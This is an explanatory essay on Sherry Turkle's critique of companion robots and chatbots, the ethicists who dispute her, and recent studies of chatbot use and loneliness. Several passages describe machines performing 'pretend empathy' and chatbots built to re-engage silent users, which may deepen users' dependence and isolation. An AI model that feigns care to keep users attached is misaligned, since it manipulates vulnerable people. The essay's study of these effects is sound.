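# Sherry Turkle's influence on debates over AI companions and human-machine relationships

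## What does Sherry Turkle say about machines that act as companions?

Sherry Turkle (born 1948) is an American sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She has a joint Harvard doctorate in sociology and personality psychology and is a licensed clinical psychologist, according to her MIT STS department profile, *Sherry Turkle*. For five decades she has studied how people feel about computers, robots and chatbots, and how those feelings change the way people think about themselves and one another. She is best known for arguing that machines that act as friends, lovers or therapists simulate care they do not feel, and that people accept the simulation far more readily than they should.

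Turkle interviews people and watches them. In *Alone Together 1*, a reader's essay on her 2011 book, Slee (2012) counts more than 700 interviews over 30 years, as well as decades of taking robots into schools and nursing homes and sending them home with children for weeks at a time. She writes up the results as stories about individuals. This is a good way to learn how one person responds to one machine, but a poor way to learn how common that response is or what the person would have done without the machine.

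### From a mirror to a machine that asks for care

In *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle treated the computer as an "evocative object", a thing that provokes people to think about themselves. A 13-year-old named Deborah told her that programming meant putting "a piece of your mind" into the machine, and that this gave her a new view of herself. Children had long judged whether a toy was alive by whether it moved on its own, but with electronic toys that could play tic-tac-toe, they asked instead whether the toy could think on its own. In *Diary* (2006), an essay for the London Review of Books, Turkle recalled that these children saw computers as rational machines and thought people were special because they had emotions.

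Turkle was not much alarmed at that stage. Her MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned a user's statements back into questions like a therapist, and he was disturbed that his students wanted to be alone with it. Turkle tried to reassure him. She thought the students were talking to the program "as if" it were a person, and that this made it no more threatening than an interactive diary. Thirty years later she wondered whether she had underestimated their connection to it.

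Toys that needed care changed Turkle's mind. The Tamagotchi, a fad of 1997, was an on-screen creature that died unless its owner fed, cleaned and amused it, and children had their parents tend it during school hours. The Furby, an owl-like robot, seemed to learn English from its owner. Sony's robot dog AIBO followed, then My Real Baby, a robot doll that cried for its bottle, and Paro, a furry robot seal for the elderly and the ill. Turkle calls these relational artifacts, objects designed to seem to have states of mind and to invite a relationship. The term dates to at least 2001, when it appeared in the title of a research grant she won. In its summary of the award, the National Science Foundation (2001) described her subject as the bond between a person and a "caring" machine, which differs from the bond with another person, a pet or a cherished object.

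Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, explains how people become attached to companion machines, or relational artifacts. The machine cries, makes eye contact or follows a person's movements. Turkle calls these signals "Darwinian buttons" and says humans evolved to read them as signs of another creature. The person responds by looking after the machine. When it then thrives or quiets down, the person feels successful as a caretaker and begins to want the machine to care in return. A teddy bear does nothing, so the child has to supply its feelings. A relational artifact prompts the child to respond to it, a change Turkle describes as one from projection to engagement. Children she met no longer argued about what a Furby could do, and one five-year-old thought hers was alive "because it might want to hug me".

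Knowing how a machine works seems to do little to stop people from treating it as a companion. Children who had just been shown how a humanoid robot at MIT worked went back to treating it as a playmate within minutes. In 2007, Turkle called nurturance the "killer app" of human bonds with computers. She restated the idea in 2025 in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, a new preface to an older book, writing, "We nurture what we love, but we love what we nurture."

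### Readiness, not technology

These observations became a warning in Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011). In *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle* (Nolan and Turkle, 2012), James Nolan reminded her that she had called it a book of repentance. She replied that this was probably too strong, since she had already voiced reservations in her earlier books about people getting stuck in simulated worlds. The title refers to being connected through technology while giving one another less attention and care. Half the book is about robots and half about phones and the internet. In *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?* (Jenkins, 2011), Turkle explained the link by saying that people are alone with robots and feel a new intimacy, while with mobile devices they are together and feel new solitudes.

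Part One of the book introduces the "robotic moment". The review in American Scientist (2011) quotes her definition, a "state of emotional—and I would say philosophical—readiness" in which people will seriously consider robots as friends, confidants and even romantic partners. Because the claim is about people's readiness, a better chatbot neither proves nor refutes it. In her view, the moment had arrived well before any machine could hold a conversation. The machines that persuaded her of this were crude. Paro cost about $6,000 and, by its inventor's account, understood some five hundred English words.

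### Miriam and the robot seal

Turkle returns most often to the case of a 72-year-old woman in a nursing home outside Boston, whom she calls Miriam. Turkle's essays of 2006 and 2007 give the fullest account. Miriam is depressed, and her son has broken off contact with her. Turkle describes her sitting with Paro, a robotic seal that can turn toward a voice and sense whether a hand is stroking it gently or roughly. Miriam comes to believe that the seal is depressed too. "Yes, you're sad, aren't you," she tells it. "It's tough out there." She strokes it again, and in trying to comfort the robot she comforts herself.

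Turkle does not deny that Paro comforted Miriam, but she objects to calling this "care", as people around Miriam did. At a 2005 symposium on "caring machines", she asked whether the title assumed that machines can care. A physician answered that a machine that cuts your toenails, bathes you or talks with you when you are lonely is a caring computer, "Same thing." Turkle disagrees, because Paro gave Miriam an occasion to tell her story but understood none of it and had no concern for her. The nurses and attendants, who felt real compassion for Miriam, were happy to see her pour out her heart to Paro. Turkle feared that researchers and industry would set a new standard under which the performance of care is care enough.

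Turkle also describes Tim, 53, who visits his mother in the same home several times a week. His mother used to sit staring at a wall. Now she holds Paro in her lap and talks to it, and Tim finds it "easier to walk out that door." Turkle asks by what standard his mother is less alone. If the bond rests on "a fundamentally deceitful exchange", she writes, it may be good for people only in the sense that it feels good.

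In the Paro scene, Turkle observed a lonely woman who felt understood by a device that understood nothing. Judging the exchange to be bad requires a further moral premise about what care is. Some details also differ slightly between accounts. Miriam was called Ruth in 2007, which may only reflect the usual disguising of research subjects. In *Alone Together*, Turkle leaves four My Real Babies in a nursing home and returns to find seven, whereas Medical Xpress (2006) reported that the staff had bought 25. These differences don't undermine the Paro scene, but much of her argument relies on stories, and readers have few other figures to check.

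### Chatbots and the word "I"

Two more of Turkle's terms come from the period of talking software. In *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* (2018), she described "artificial intimacy", the sense of closeness that people get from machines that perform empathy, as "yet another form of A.I." She was using "pretend empathy" for the display of understanding and care with no feeling behind it by December 2023, when the Harvard Gazette reported her keynote in *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends*. She had already written in 2018 that robots can "perform empathy" in a conversation about your mother or your child while having no experience of either relationship.

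Turkle's new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, went on sale on September 29, 2026. It examines how people talk to machines throughout life, from children's first attachments to the way people face death. According to the summary on MIT STS's page for the book, Turkle's central worry is that people begin to think "pretend empathy is empathy enough".

Turkle's first objection is that chatbots call themselves "I". "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots," she told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*. A speaker who uses "I" presents itself as someone with a point of view and a stake in the conversation. A chatbot predicts the next words in a sentence. It has no body and no life in which the user plays a part, and it makes no difference to it whether the user goes off to cook pasta or to commit suicide. People are nonetheless "biologically wired" to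 respond. She distinguishes this from ordinary anthropomorphism, such as naming a car, where the illusion comes entirely from the human. In her view, even a chatbot that gives excellent advice deceives the user about who is giving it if it speaks in the first person.

Her other complaint is that chatbots are too easy. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her as saying that they soothe anxiety and affirm the user, and so provide "mirrors rather than relationships". Human company involves disagreement, boredom and other people's needs, and Turkle thinks people learn empathy by putting up with this friction. One of her examples is an eight-year-old in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and thinks of them as the same kind of thing.

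Turkle feels the attraction of these machines herself. Her mother, Harriet, died of cancer in 1968, having hidden the illness from Turkle, who was in college. More than half a century later, as So (2026) recounts in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives*, a research associate fed Turkle's 2021 memoir into ChatGPT and instructed it to play Harriet. The memoir gave the program details such as summers at Rockaway and a photograph that won a baby contest. Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, and the program replied by describing a quiet, warm morning by the sea. She found the words sentimental and full of clichés, and she knew that nobody was there. Yet she could not take her eyes off the screen, and she went on to ask why Harriet had left her father. Turkle has studied this effect since ELIZA, so her reaction suggests that understanding it and disliking the prose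 may not protect people much. This is a single case, though, and a grieving daughter whose memoir the program can draw on is not a typical user.

### Four claims

Turkle objects to machines as companions, but not to robots that deliver medicine, reach high shelves or detect a fall. She makes four independent claims: that simulated care deceives people, that machine company displaces human company, that it lowers what people expect of one another, and that it lets societies avoid paying for human care.

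Turkle's charge of deception is mainly a moral one and does not depend on how many users believe that a chatbot cares about them. In a 2024 talk, she said that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying even though they realize it is not authentic, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot*. She is troubled less by false belief than by people giving machines a response that humans evolved to give to creatures who could return it. When roboticists told her that people perform for one another too, she answered that a person who feigns interest could also have felt it, while a robot "can only pretend". The central question is whether comfort is worth less when nobody is giving it, and two brothers in *Alone Together* disagree about this. The elder wants to buy a Paro for their depressed 94-year-old mother, who has just lost her husband of seventy years. The younger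 replies that she has a right to be sad and needs people who have had losses of their own.

Whether companion machines displace human contact is a factual question, and researchers can look for evidence in hours spent, visits made and friends seen. Turkle's most vivid evidence is Edna, 82, who spent most of an hour feeding and soothing a My Real Baby while her two-year-old great-granddaughter tried to get her attention. Edna told the child to lower her voice because the baby was asleep. But this was one afternoon with a new object, and Edna said afterward that she would not want one at home. Tim found it easier to leave his mother. Turkle asks whether people like him will feel less need to visit, but she does not report that he came less often. In her nursing-home work, however, most residents chose a member of the research team over a robot when given the choice.

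Turkle's claim about expectations is also testable, but with much more difficulty. She argues that people who practice sharing feelings with machines get used to a narrower emotional range, then apply the lower standard to everyone. In 2018 she described a slide from "better than nothing" to "better than anything", in which people first accept robots in place of absent people, then come to see them as better than the people who are present, because robots will not leave, fall ill or die. Her wording has become stronger over time. In 2011 she said people "may" lower their expectations, but by 2018 she said children "will lose" the ability to have empathy if they relate too consistently to machines. To check this, researchers would have to follow people for years and separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people started using them. Even then, the results would not settle whether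 the change is bad. Graduate students who watched the tape of Edna expected the next generation to confide in pets, avatars, robots and people, and most of them saw little wrong with it.

Turkle treats the funding of care as a political question. When fifth graders asked her, "Don't we have people for these jobs?", she took from the question that a shortage of caregivers is "a social choice". In 2026 she made the same point about chatbot therapists, arguing that governments and companies defund therapy and social work, and the technology industry then offers a machine to fill the gap. Researchers can find out whether institutions that adopt companion machines go on to cut staff, but research can't settle whether the old and the lonely have a claim on human attention. The strongest objection to Turkle's view is that much human care is bad, and she reports it from a former colleague, Richard,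 whom a car accident had left severely disabled. One aide pulled him by the hair and another dragged him by his tubes, and he said a robot would never do that. He still preferred the aide, because she "had a story" that he could find out about. But several elderly people told Turkle they would rather have a robot bathe them.

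## How have robot researchers and ethicists used and disputed her ideas?

Turkle has worked with roboticists as well as criticizing their field. In the summer of 2001, she and two MIT roboticists, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, introduced sixty children to the robots Kismet and Cog. Breazeal had designed Kismet to behave like an infant who cannot yet talk. It was a head on a platform, with doll's eyes, false eyelashes and lips of red rubber tubing, and it babbled, made faces and sometimes repeated a word. Scassellati's Cog was a silent metal torso that looked toward people and copied their arm movements.

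### Sixty children and two robots

Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues report in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* (2004) that families volunteered after seeing invitations to a study of what children think about robots. Each child spent about 20 minutes one-on-one with a robot while staff watched. The children also answered questions such as "Could this robot be a friend?" and then joined a group session with the robot and a roboticist. The paper gives their ages as 8 to 13 but describes several who were 5, 6 or 7, and Turkle later gave the range as 5 to 13.

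One of Cog's arms did not work all summer, and Kismet at times could not hear or speak properly. The children made excuses for the robots, deciding that Kismet was asleep, shy or deaf. A six-year-old who knew no Korean was sure it was speaking Korean. Eugene, 8, pleaded with Kismet to say "I love you" until it made a sound that he took for the words. When Kismet stopped talking to another boy, whose older brothers liked to beat him up, the boy concluded that it preferred his brothers.

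Scassellati thought it was wrong to let children leave the laboratory believing Cog was alive. He showed thirty of them the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed what it saw, then let them control its movements. The team expected the children to see Cog differently afterward, but the demonstration had "very little visible effect". Blair, 9, said Cog seemed more alive once she had moved it herself. Turkle and her colleagues compare the demonstration to telling a child that a best friend's mind is made up of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, which the child may accept while carrying on with the friendship.

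This is the study's most important result, because explaining how a machine works is the obvious remedy for misplaced attachment to it. But the evidence is thin, since the researchers judged the effect by watching and talking to the children, and they report no comparison group that skipped the demonstration. A few children who had seen the robots as mechanisms from the start became surer of that view. Others liked the robots but doubted that they could be friends. Philip, 12, said a robot "could have a broken eye, but not a heartbreak".

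### Furbies at home, dolls in the nursing home

In another study, thirty elementary-school children took Furbies home. Turkle recounts in her 2007 paper on authenticity that most of them believed they had taught the toy English. In fact, a Furby gradually switches to simple English phrases no matter what the child says to it. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

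The National Science Foundation describes a study in which Turkle gave Furbies, AIBOs and My Real Babies to forty older people. Some explored the robots as gadgets, while others treated them as alive but recoiled from bonding with them. Jonathan, 74, kept a My Real Baby in his room and wished it were smarter, because he would rather tell his problems to a robot than to a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. Andy, also 74, thought his doll resembled his ex-wife and liked waking up to see its face.

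Roboticists also became attached to robots. When Breazeal finished her doctorate and left the laboratory, Kismet had to stay behind, and she described a sharp sense of loss. A ten-year-old who overheard graduate students discussing this objected, "But Cynthia is Kismet's mother."

### What comfort does not settle

The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues proposed benchmarks for judging interaction between people and robots, including imitation, mutual relating and authenticity. Turkle answered in a 2007 paper that such benchmarks measure people. If a woman feels that a robot seal understands her, researchers can record the feeling and show that she is calmer. From this they learn how readily she responds to eye contact and touch, but not whether the seal understood her.

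Turkle holds that both parties to an authentic relationship must be capable of the feelings involved, even if one sometimes fakes or withholds those feelings. She does not rule out that machines could change, and in her paper she leaves open whether robots could ever "deserve" the feelings they already arouse.

All this shows that comfort does not prove there is a relationship, but not that the comfort is bad for anyone. To show that it is bad, Turkle needs the premise that a person's life can get worse even while she feels better. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) supplies this premise in *Robots in aged care*. He imagines a future in which only robots look after the very old, and calls it a dystopia because he thinks welfare has objective elements that happiness does not capture. Anyone who thinks welfare consists only in how people feel will reject the premise, and can accept Turkle's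 observations without sharing her alarm.

Turkle also uses her key word, authenticity, loosely. A critic at the sociology site The Society Pages complains that she makes authenticity and intimacy central to *Alone Together* without systematically defining either. One of her favorite stories shows the problem. In 2005 she took her 14-year-old daughter to a museum exhibit on Darwin, where a live Galápagos turtle lay motionless in a cage. "They could have used a robot," her daughter said, and several other children agreed that a live one was unnecessary. Turkle reads this as a crisis of authenticity, but children who would accept a robot in an exhibit may still want a living friend. Her daughter also thought it a shame to bring the turtle so far just to cage it, which sounds more like sympathy for a living thing than indifference to it.

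### What later writers took from her

Turkle's influence on the ethics of elder care is easy to overstate, because ethicists in that field were reaching similar conclusions in the same years. In *In the hands of machines?*, Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006) argued that it is "actually unethical" to try to substitute robots for genuine social interaction, and that people feel loved by robots mostly because they are mistaken about what robots are. Robert Sparrow had already made the argument about robot pets in 2002, and the resemblance to Turkle's position is not by itself evidence that the Sparrows took theirs from her.

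Amanda and Noel Sharkey cite Turkle alongside the Sparrows when they discuss deception in *Granny and the robots* (2012). They quote a 2006 paper in which Turkle and her colleagues consider a parent or child exchanging "I love you" with a robot and write that the prospect "does not feel completely comfortable". The Sharkeys use the quotation as supporting testimony of a respected researcher's unease, rather than as a finding or a premise. They take their evidence about health from other sources, such as a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which the lonelier participants were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Such a correlation can't prove that loneliness causes the disease, but it supports the worry about lost human contact in a way that Turkle's interviews cannot.

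Other researchers have taken questions or vocabulary from her. Stefania Druga and Randi Williams, who study how children judge smart toys, drew inspiration from *The Second Self*, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Should children form emotional bonds with robots*. They found that children aged 3 and 4 were unsure whether the robots were smarter than they were, while those aged 6 to 10 believed the robots were smarter. These results do not depend on Turkle's work. Philosophers writing about chatbots have credited her with the phrase "pretend empathy" when setting out the view that software cannot be a friend because it cannot care, though they still have to defend the claim that it cannot care.

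### Is it deception?

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) point out that a published set of robotics principles forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, but they say it needs more detail on what counts as deception and when it is wrong. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already analyzed the charge that robots deceive in his 2011 paper *Are emotional robots deceptive?* He replies to the Sparrows and does not cite Turkle, but his points are also relevant to her work. He thinks people who call a robot deceptive may mean that it intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, or that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not.

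Intention is the easiest to dismiss, because robots have none and their designers usually just want people to interact with them naturally. Turkle can grant this, because her complaint is that designers set out to trigger a response. In the case of Kismet, for example, Breazeal and a co-author had written that an infant-like appearance could lead people to "switch on their baby-scheme" and treat the robot as a creature in need of protection. Such a design can work on someone who holds no false belief.

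Coeckelbergh asks why it should matter that a robot's emotions are artificial if people enjoy communicating with it. He observes that nobody minds when children feel for talking bears and rabbits in films. Turkle's best reply would be that a companion robot, unlike a rabbit in a film, looks at the child, says her name and asks for a hug, which encourages her to think that it has feelings about her.

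Much then depends on what the user believes. In a doctoral thesis, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes people who believe a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from those who only imagine it and are playing a game. Turkle once put ELIZA's users in the second group but later wondered whether she was right. Eugene is hard to place in either group. He had to coax the words out of Kismet, yet the researchers saw "intense relief" when he thought he heard them.

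Drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to us, Coeckelbergh argues that a robot can appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and that neither appearance has priority. He concludes that experts are being paternalistic when they tell a contented owner that her robot is only a machine. The Cog study partly supports him, since children moved between the two views without apparent strain. But the two views lead people to expect different things. An owner who sees her robot as a friend may expect it to worry when she stops answering, but it will do nothing unless somebody has programmed it to check. This is a practical reason to prefer the machine description, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what robots really are.

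Coeckelbergh would replace "authentic" emotional responses with "appropriate" ones, and he thinks people and robots will have to learn what is appropriate in each setting. He admits he does not know whether a future change in values would be good, because we have only our present values to judge by. This is his real disagreement with Turkle, who fears that people will adjust their standards to what machines can offer. A test of appropriateness could not detect that decline, because it would change along with the standards. In practice they are closer than this suggests, since Coeckelbergh agrees with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce an old person's human contact is a moral problem.

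### Can a robot be a friend, or a lover?

The legal philosopher John Danaher accepts that robots can be friends. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he starts from Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness or pleasure and a higher kind based on virtue. Virtue friends share values, are honest with each other, meet as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say a robot can do none of this because it has no inner life. Danaher replies that nobody has access to a human friend's inner life either. "All we ever have to go on is their performance," he writes, so a robot that performed equally well would give us equal grounds for friendship. He concedes that the robots of 2017 did not perform well enough, though chatbots have since made that seem outdated, at least for conversation. He defended the same conclusion at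 greater length in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

Turkle replies that a friend's behavior matters because of the feeling it expresses. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, adds that knowing how an AI system works undermines its behavior as evidence of feeling, just as audiences discount an actor's declarations of love because they know the actor is performing.

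This argument needs some repair, because Turkle herself remarks that seeing a scan of someone's brain does not stop us from relating to that person. Knowing the mechanism therefore cannot be enough to rule out friendship. The relevant difference is how the behavior came about. Other people have bodies and histories much like ours, so when they act as we do when we are fond of someone, fondness is a good explanation. Engineers build or train a companion machine to show affection, and it would do so whether or not it felt anything. Its behavior is therefore much weaker evidence of affection than a person's, even if the two look identical. I think this is the best answer to Danaher, though it leaves open whether some future machine might really care.

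Danaher argues that even if robots can't be friends in the highest sense, they can be useful or pleasant ones, as many human friends are. Helen Ryland takes a similar middle position in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, arguing that some degree of friendship with social robots is possible now. Turkle would answer that people slide from seeing robots as "better than nothing" to seeing them as "better than anything". Danaher finds this sort of worry overstated. He thinks it fanciful that anyone would force old people to deal only with robots, and he suggests that a robot's help could make a dependent person and a carer more equal. Turkle already accepts robots that fetch and lift, so she could agree with much of this. But her worry does not require force. Danaher himself expects families to hand over care that they find unpleasant, and a mother whose visitors gradually stop coming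 can end up with only a robot for company without anyone deciding that she should.

David Levy, an expert on computer chess, argued in his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots* that psychologists know a good deal about why people fall in love, and that engineers could build many of the causes into a machine. He pointed out that people already love pets and virtual creatures, and argued that if a robot behaves as though it has feelings, we have little reason to deny that it does. He expected lonely people to benefit most. In *Alone Together*, Turkle called his view an emotional dumbing down that turns away from the difficulties of living with another person.

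Turkle's own research supports half of Levy's case, since people bonded with machines much cruder than those he had in mind. One graduate student told Turkle she would trade in her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it produced "caring behavior". Levy could cite the student as evidence of demand for robot partners, while Turkle takes her as evidence of how alone people feel with each other. But Levy's argument moves from what causes love to what makes it worth having, and the two can differ, since a drug that produced the same feelings would not be a good partner for that reason alone.

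Turkle's standard is harder to defend when the human alternative is a paid worker. Slee, in *Alone Together II* (2012), points to personal trainers and massage therapists, who use the language of caring while doing a job. Turkle usually replies that a person could at least have cared. That is true, but a patient who only ever gets a routine smile gains little from the possibility. Her argument works best for friends and family, because people want more than good service from them.

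### What interviews cannot show

Turkle's interviews cannot show whether attachment to machines is harmful, and they also leave open how common it is. She and her colleagues called the Kismet and Cog study "exploratory and qualitative". The children came from families interested enough in robots to volunteer, and each child spent about 50 minutes with the robots. The researchers did not track whether the children later played less with other children. The adults in the room also steered some of the conversation. When Jazmyn, 9, said that a new version of Cog should be able to dance, Scassellati asked whether it should dance for her or with her, and then whether she wanted to dance with it. She enthusiastically said yes, but her answer is weak evidence of what she would have wanted unprompted.

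Studies that favor companion robots have similar weaknesses, as the Sharkeys point out. In one trial, residents of long-term care homes became less lonely after spending time with an AIBO, and they benefited as much as residents who spent time with a real dog. But the comparison group got no visits at all, and a person who sat and held the residents' hands might have helped more than either the robot or the dog. Novelty matters too. The director of a Japanese care home said that residents lost interest in a talking robot called ifbot after about a month. If attachment often fades that fast, Turkle's observations of first encounters overstate its strength.

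Her method still found things that a loneliness questionnaire would have missed, such as the excuses children made for a broken robot.

Turkle resists comparing a robot's company with having none. In *Relational artifacts*, his notes on one of her seminars, Joseph Reagle asks whether robots are acceptable for children and old people when real companionship is unavailable. He records that Turkle refuses to answer the question as stated and challenges its assumptions. This is consistent with her view that a shortage of caregivers is a social choice. But a nursing home manager has to decide with the staff she has this year, and her choice may well be between giving residents a robot and leaving them without company.

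## Do studies of companion chatbots support her warnings?

Since 2023, several research groups have studied whether chatbot companionship helps people, mostly adults living at home. Their results support Turkle's observation that people take comfort from software that feels nothing, but they give weaker support to her warnings. People who turn to chatbots for company tend to be worse off, but the studies rarely show whether the chatbot use came first. The evidence that chatbots lower what people expect of one another is indirect. Few of the researchers set out to test Turkle's claims.

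### Fifteen minutes of relief

The consumer research paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment in which online workers spent 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI companion, some with another participant, and some with a chatbot they believed was a person. Others watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. Everyone answered questions about loneliness before and after. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the change measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small.

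| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 decrease |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 decrease |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 decrease |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 decrease (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 increase |

The chatbot did as well as the human, but the human was a stranger chatting by text. Turkle compares machines with friends, relatives and visitors, whom the experiment did not test. The groups were also small, so the lack of a significant effect for YouTube is weak evidence that videos do not help.

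In a second experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion chatbot for about 15 minutes a day for a week. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations and messaged users if they fell silent. A control group of 362 people only reported their loneliness once a day. Average loneliness in the chatbot group fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. Over the whole week, the group's loneliness after chatting was about five points lower than the control group's, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

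Loneliness gradually fell in both groups, perhaps because people felt cared for when asked the daily questions. The chatbot users felt some relief each day, but there is no clear sign that it built up over time, so the chatbot seems to have eased loneliness temporarily more than it resolved it.

Turkle can accept all of this, because she never denied that the robot seal comforted Miriam. She worries about the effects of years of use and about people gradually ceasing to visit, and a week is too short to show either. De Freitas and colleagues also provide some support for her account of why the comfort works. In a further experiment, the relief depended especially on whether people felt heard, and the researchers say that these systems are incapable of real concern.

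Turkle's warnings fit less well with the finding that people expected the chatbot to leave them lonelier than it did. And when the researchers asked 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion, which suggests that what Turkle calls the "robotic moment" had not reached these participants.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

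In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a larger and longer trial. They enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomized the topic, so that some people had personal conversations, some impersonal ones, and some talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. Their paper cites a review of *Alone Together*, but the trial compared chatbot designs and did not test Turkle's claims directly.

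Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. However, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with other people, whichever group they were in.

Random assignment makes groups similar at the outset, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Only the comparisons of voices and topics have this advantage. People chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and whatever led some to use it heavily may also have made them lonely.

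Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are lonely. Thirty of the 50 lonely people use the chatbot heavily because they have fewer people to talk to, and 10 of the other 50 also use it heavily. Of the 40 heavy users, 30 (75%) are lonely, compared with 20 of the 60 light users (33%), so heavy users are more than twice as likely to be lonely.

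The researchers guarded against this by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. That helps, but people's circumstances can change within a month. Suppose instead that all 100 people begin with a loneliness score of 2, and that 20 of them go through a breakup in the second week, which raises their score to 3. Fifteen of those 20 use the chatbot heavily for comfort, and 15 of the other 80 are also heavy users. The 30 heavy users finish with an average score of 2.5 and the 70 light users with about 2.1. Adjusting for starting scores cannot remove this gap, because everyone started with the same score.

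Heavy use may well make some people lonelier, but this trial cannot separate that explanation from the other one. A trial that assigned some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour could. The actual trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so although participants were on average less lonely at the end, they might have been anyway.

The weaker correlations in the data do not all support Turkle's warnings. People who came to see the chatbot as a friend socialized slightly less by the end of the study, while those who thought it recognized their distress and showed concern socialized slightly more. Both associations were tiny, with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the second is the opposite of what we would expect if pretend empathy reliably drew people away from one another.

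### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites a 2007 paper by Turkle among the sources of the concern that chatbots may harm or displace human relationships. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

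This is the most direct evidence on displacement, and it counts against a large, rapid effect. It cannot rule out a small or slow one, since each group had fewer than 80 people and the study lasted only three weeks.

The one difference between the groups was that, after one week and again after two, the Replika users agreed more strongly that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", with averages of about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The chatbot may have made people more interested in human company or, as Turkle could argue, left their need for it unmet. The questions don't distinguish between these explanations.

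Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their human relationships. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to their scores on the separate scale of social health. People may therefore believe that a chatbot has improved their social lives when little has changed.

The same doubt applies to an earlier survey. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) mention Turkle's caution about turning to technology to remedy a lack of social connection, but report that users view the effects more positively. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, 82 regular Replika users rated its effect on their social interactions at 5.2, on their relationships with family and friends at 4.8 and on their self-esteem at 5.6. A comparison group of 135 non-users, asked to imagine such a relationship,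 gave ratings close to neutral.

The researchers found the users through a Reddit forum devoted to Replika. People whom the app had bored or hurt had probably left, so the survey shows that satisfied users exist but not how typical they are. Some of the written comments are more ambivalent than the ratings. One user wrote that the chatbot helped them "remember what human contact is like", and that this sometimes made them truly sad.

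### What happens over months

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively or shared more about themselves. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbots.

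But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, the reverse of what the MIT and OpenAI researchers found for time spent. The amount of use apparently means little without knowing who the users are and what they use the chatbot for. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, headlined its report on research from the same laboratory *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Readers could easily take this as a causal claim, but a correlation between companionship and low well-being cannot establish cause.

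Questioning the same people repeatedly gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. In research of this kind described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated afterward. The researchers also asked about breakups, moves and other upheavals, which deals with part of the problem in the second example above. Such questions can still miss some changes, such as a friendship that fades without any event to report.

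This is better evidence for Turkle's worry than any correlation measured at one moment, because she describes roughly this kind of loop. An Aalto University team that studied two years of companion use reached a similar conclusion. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that seeking emotional support from a companion can pull users away from important human relationships.

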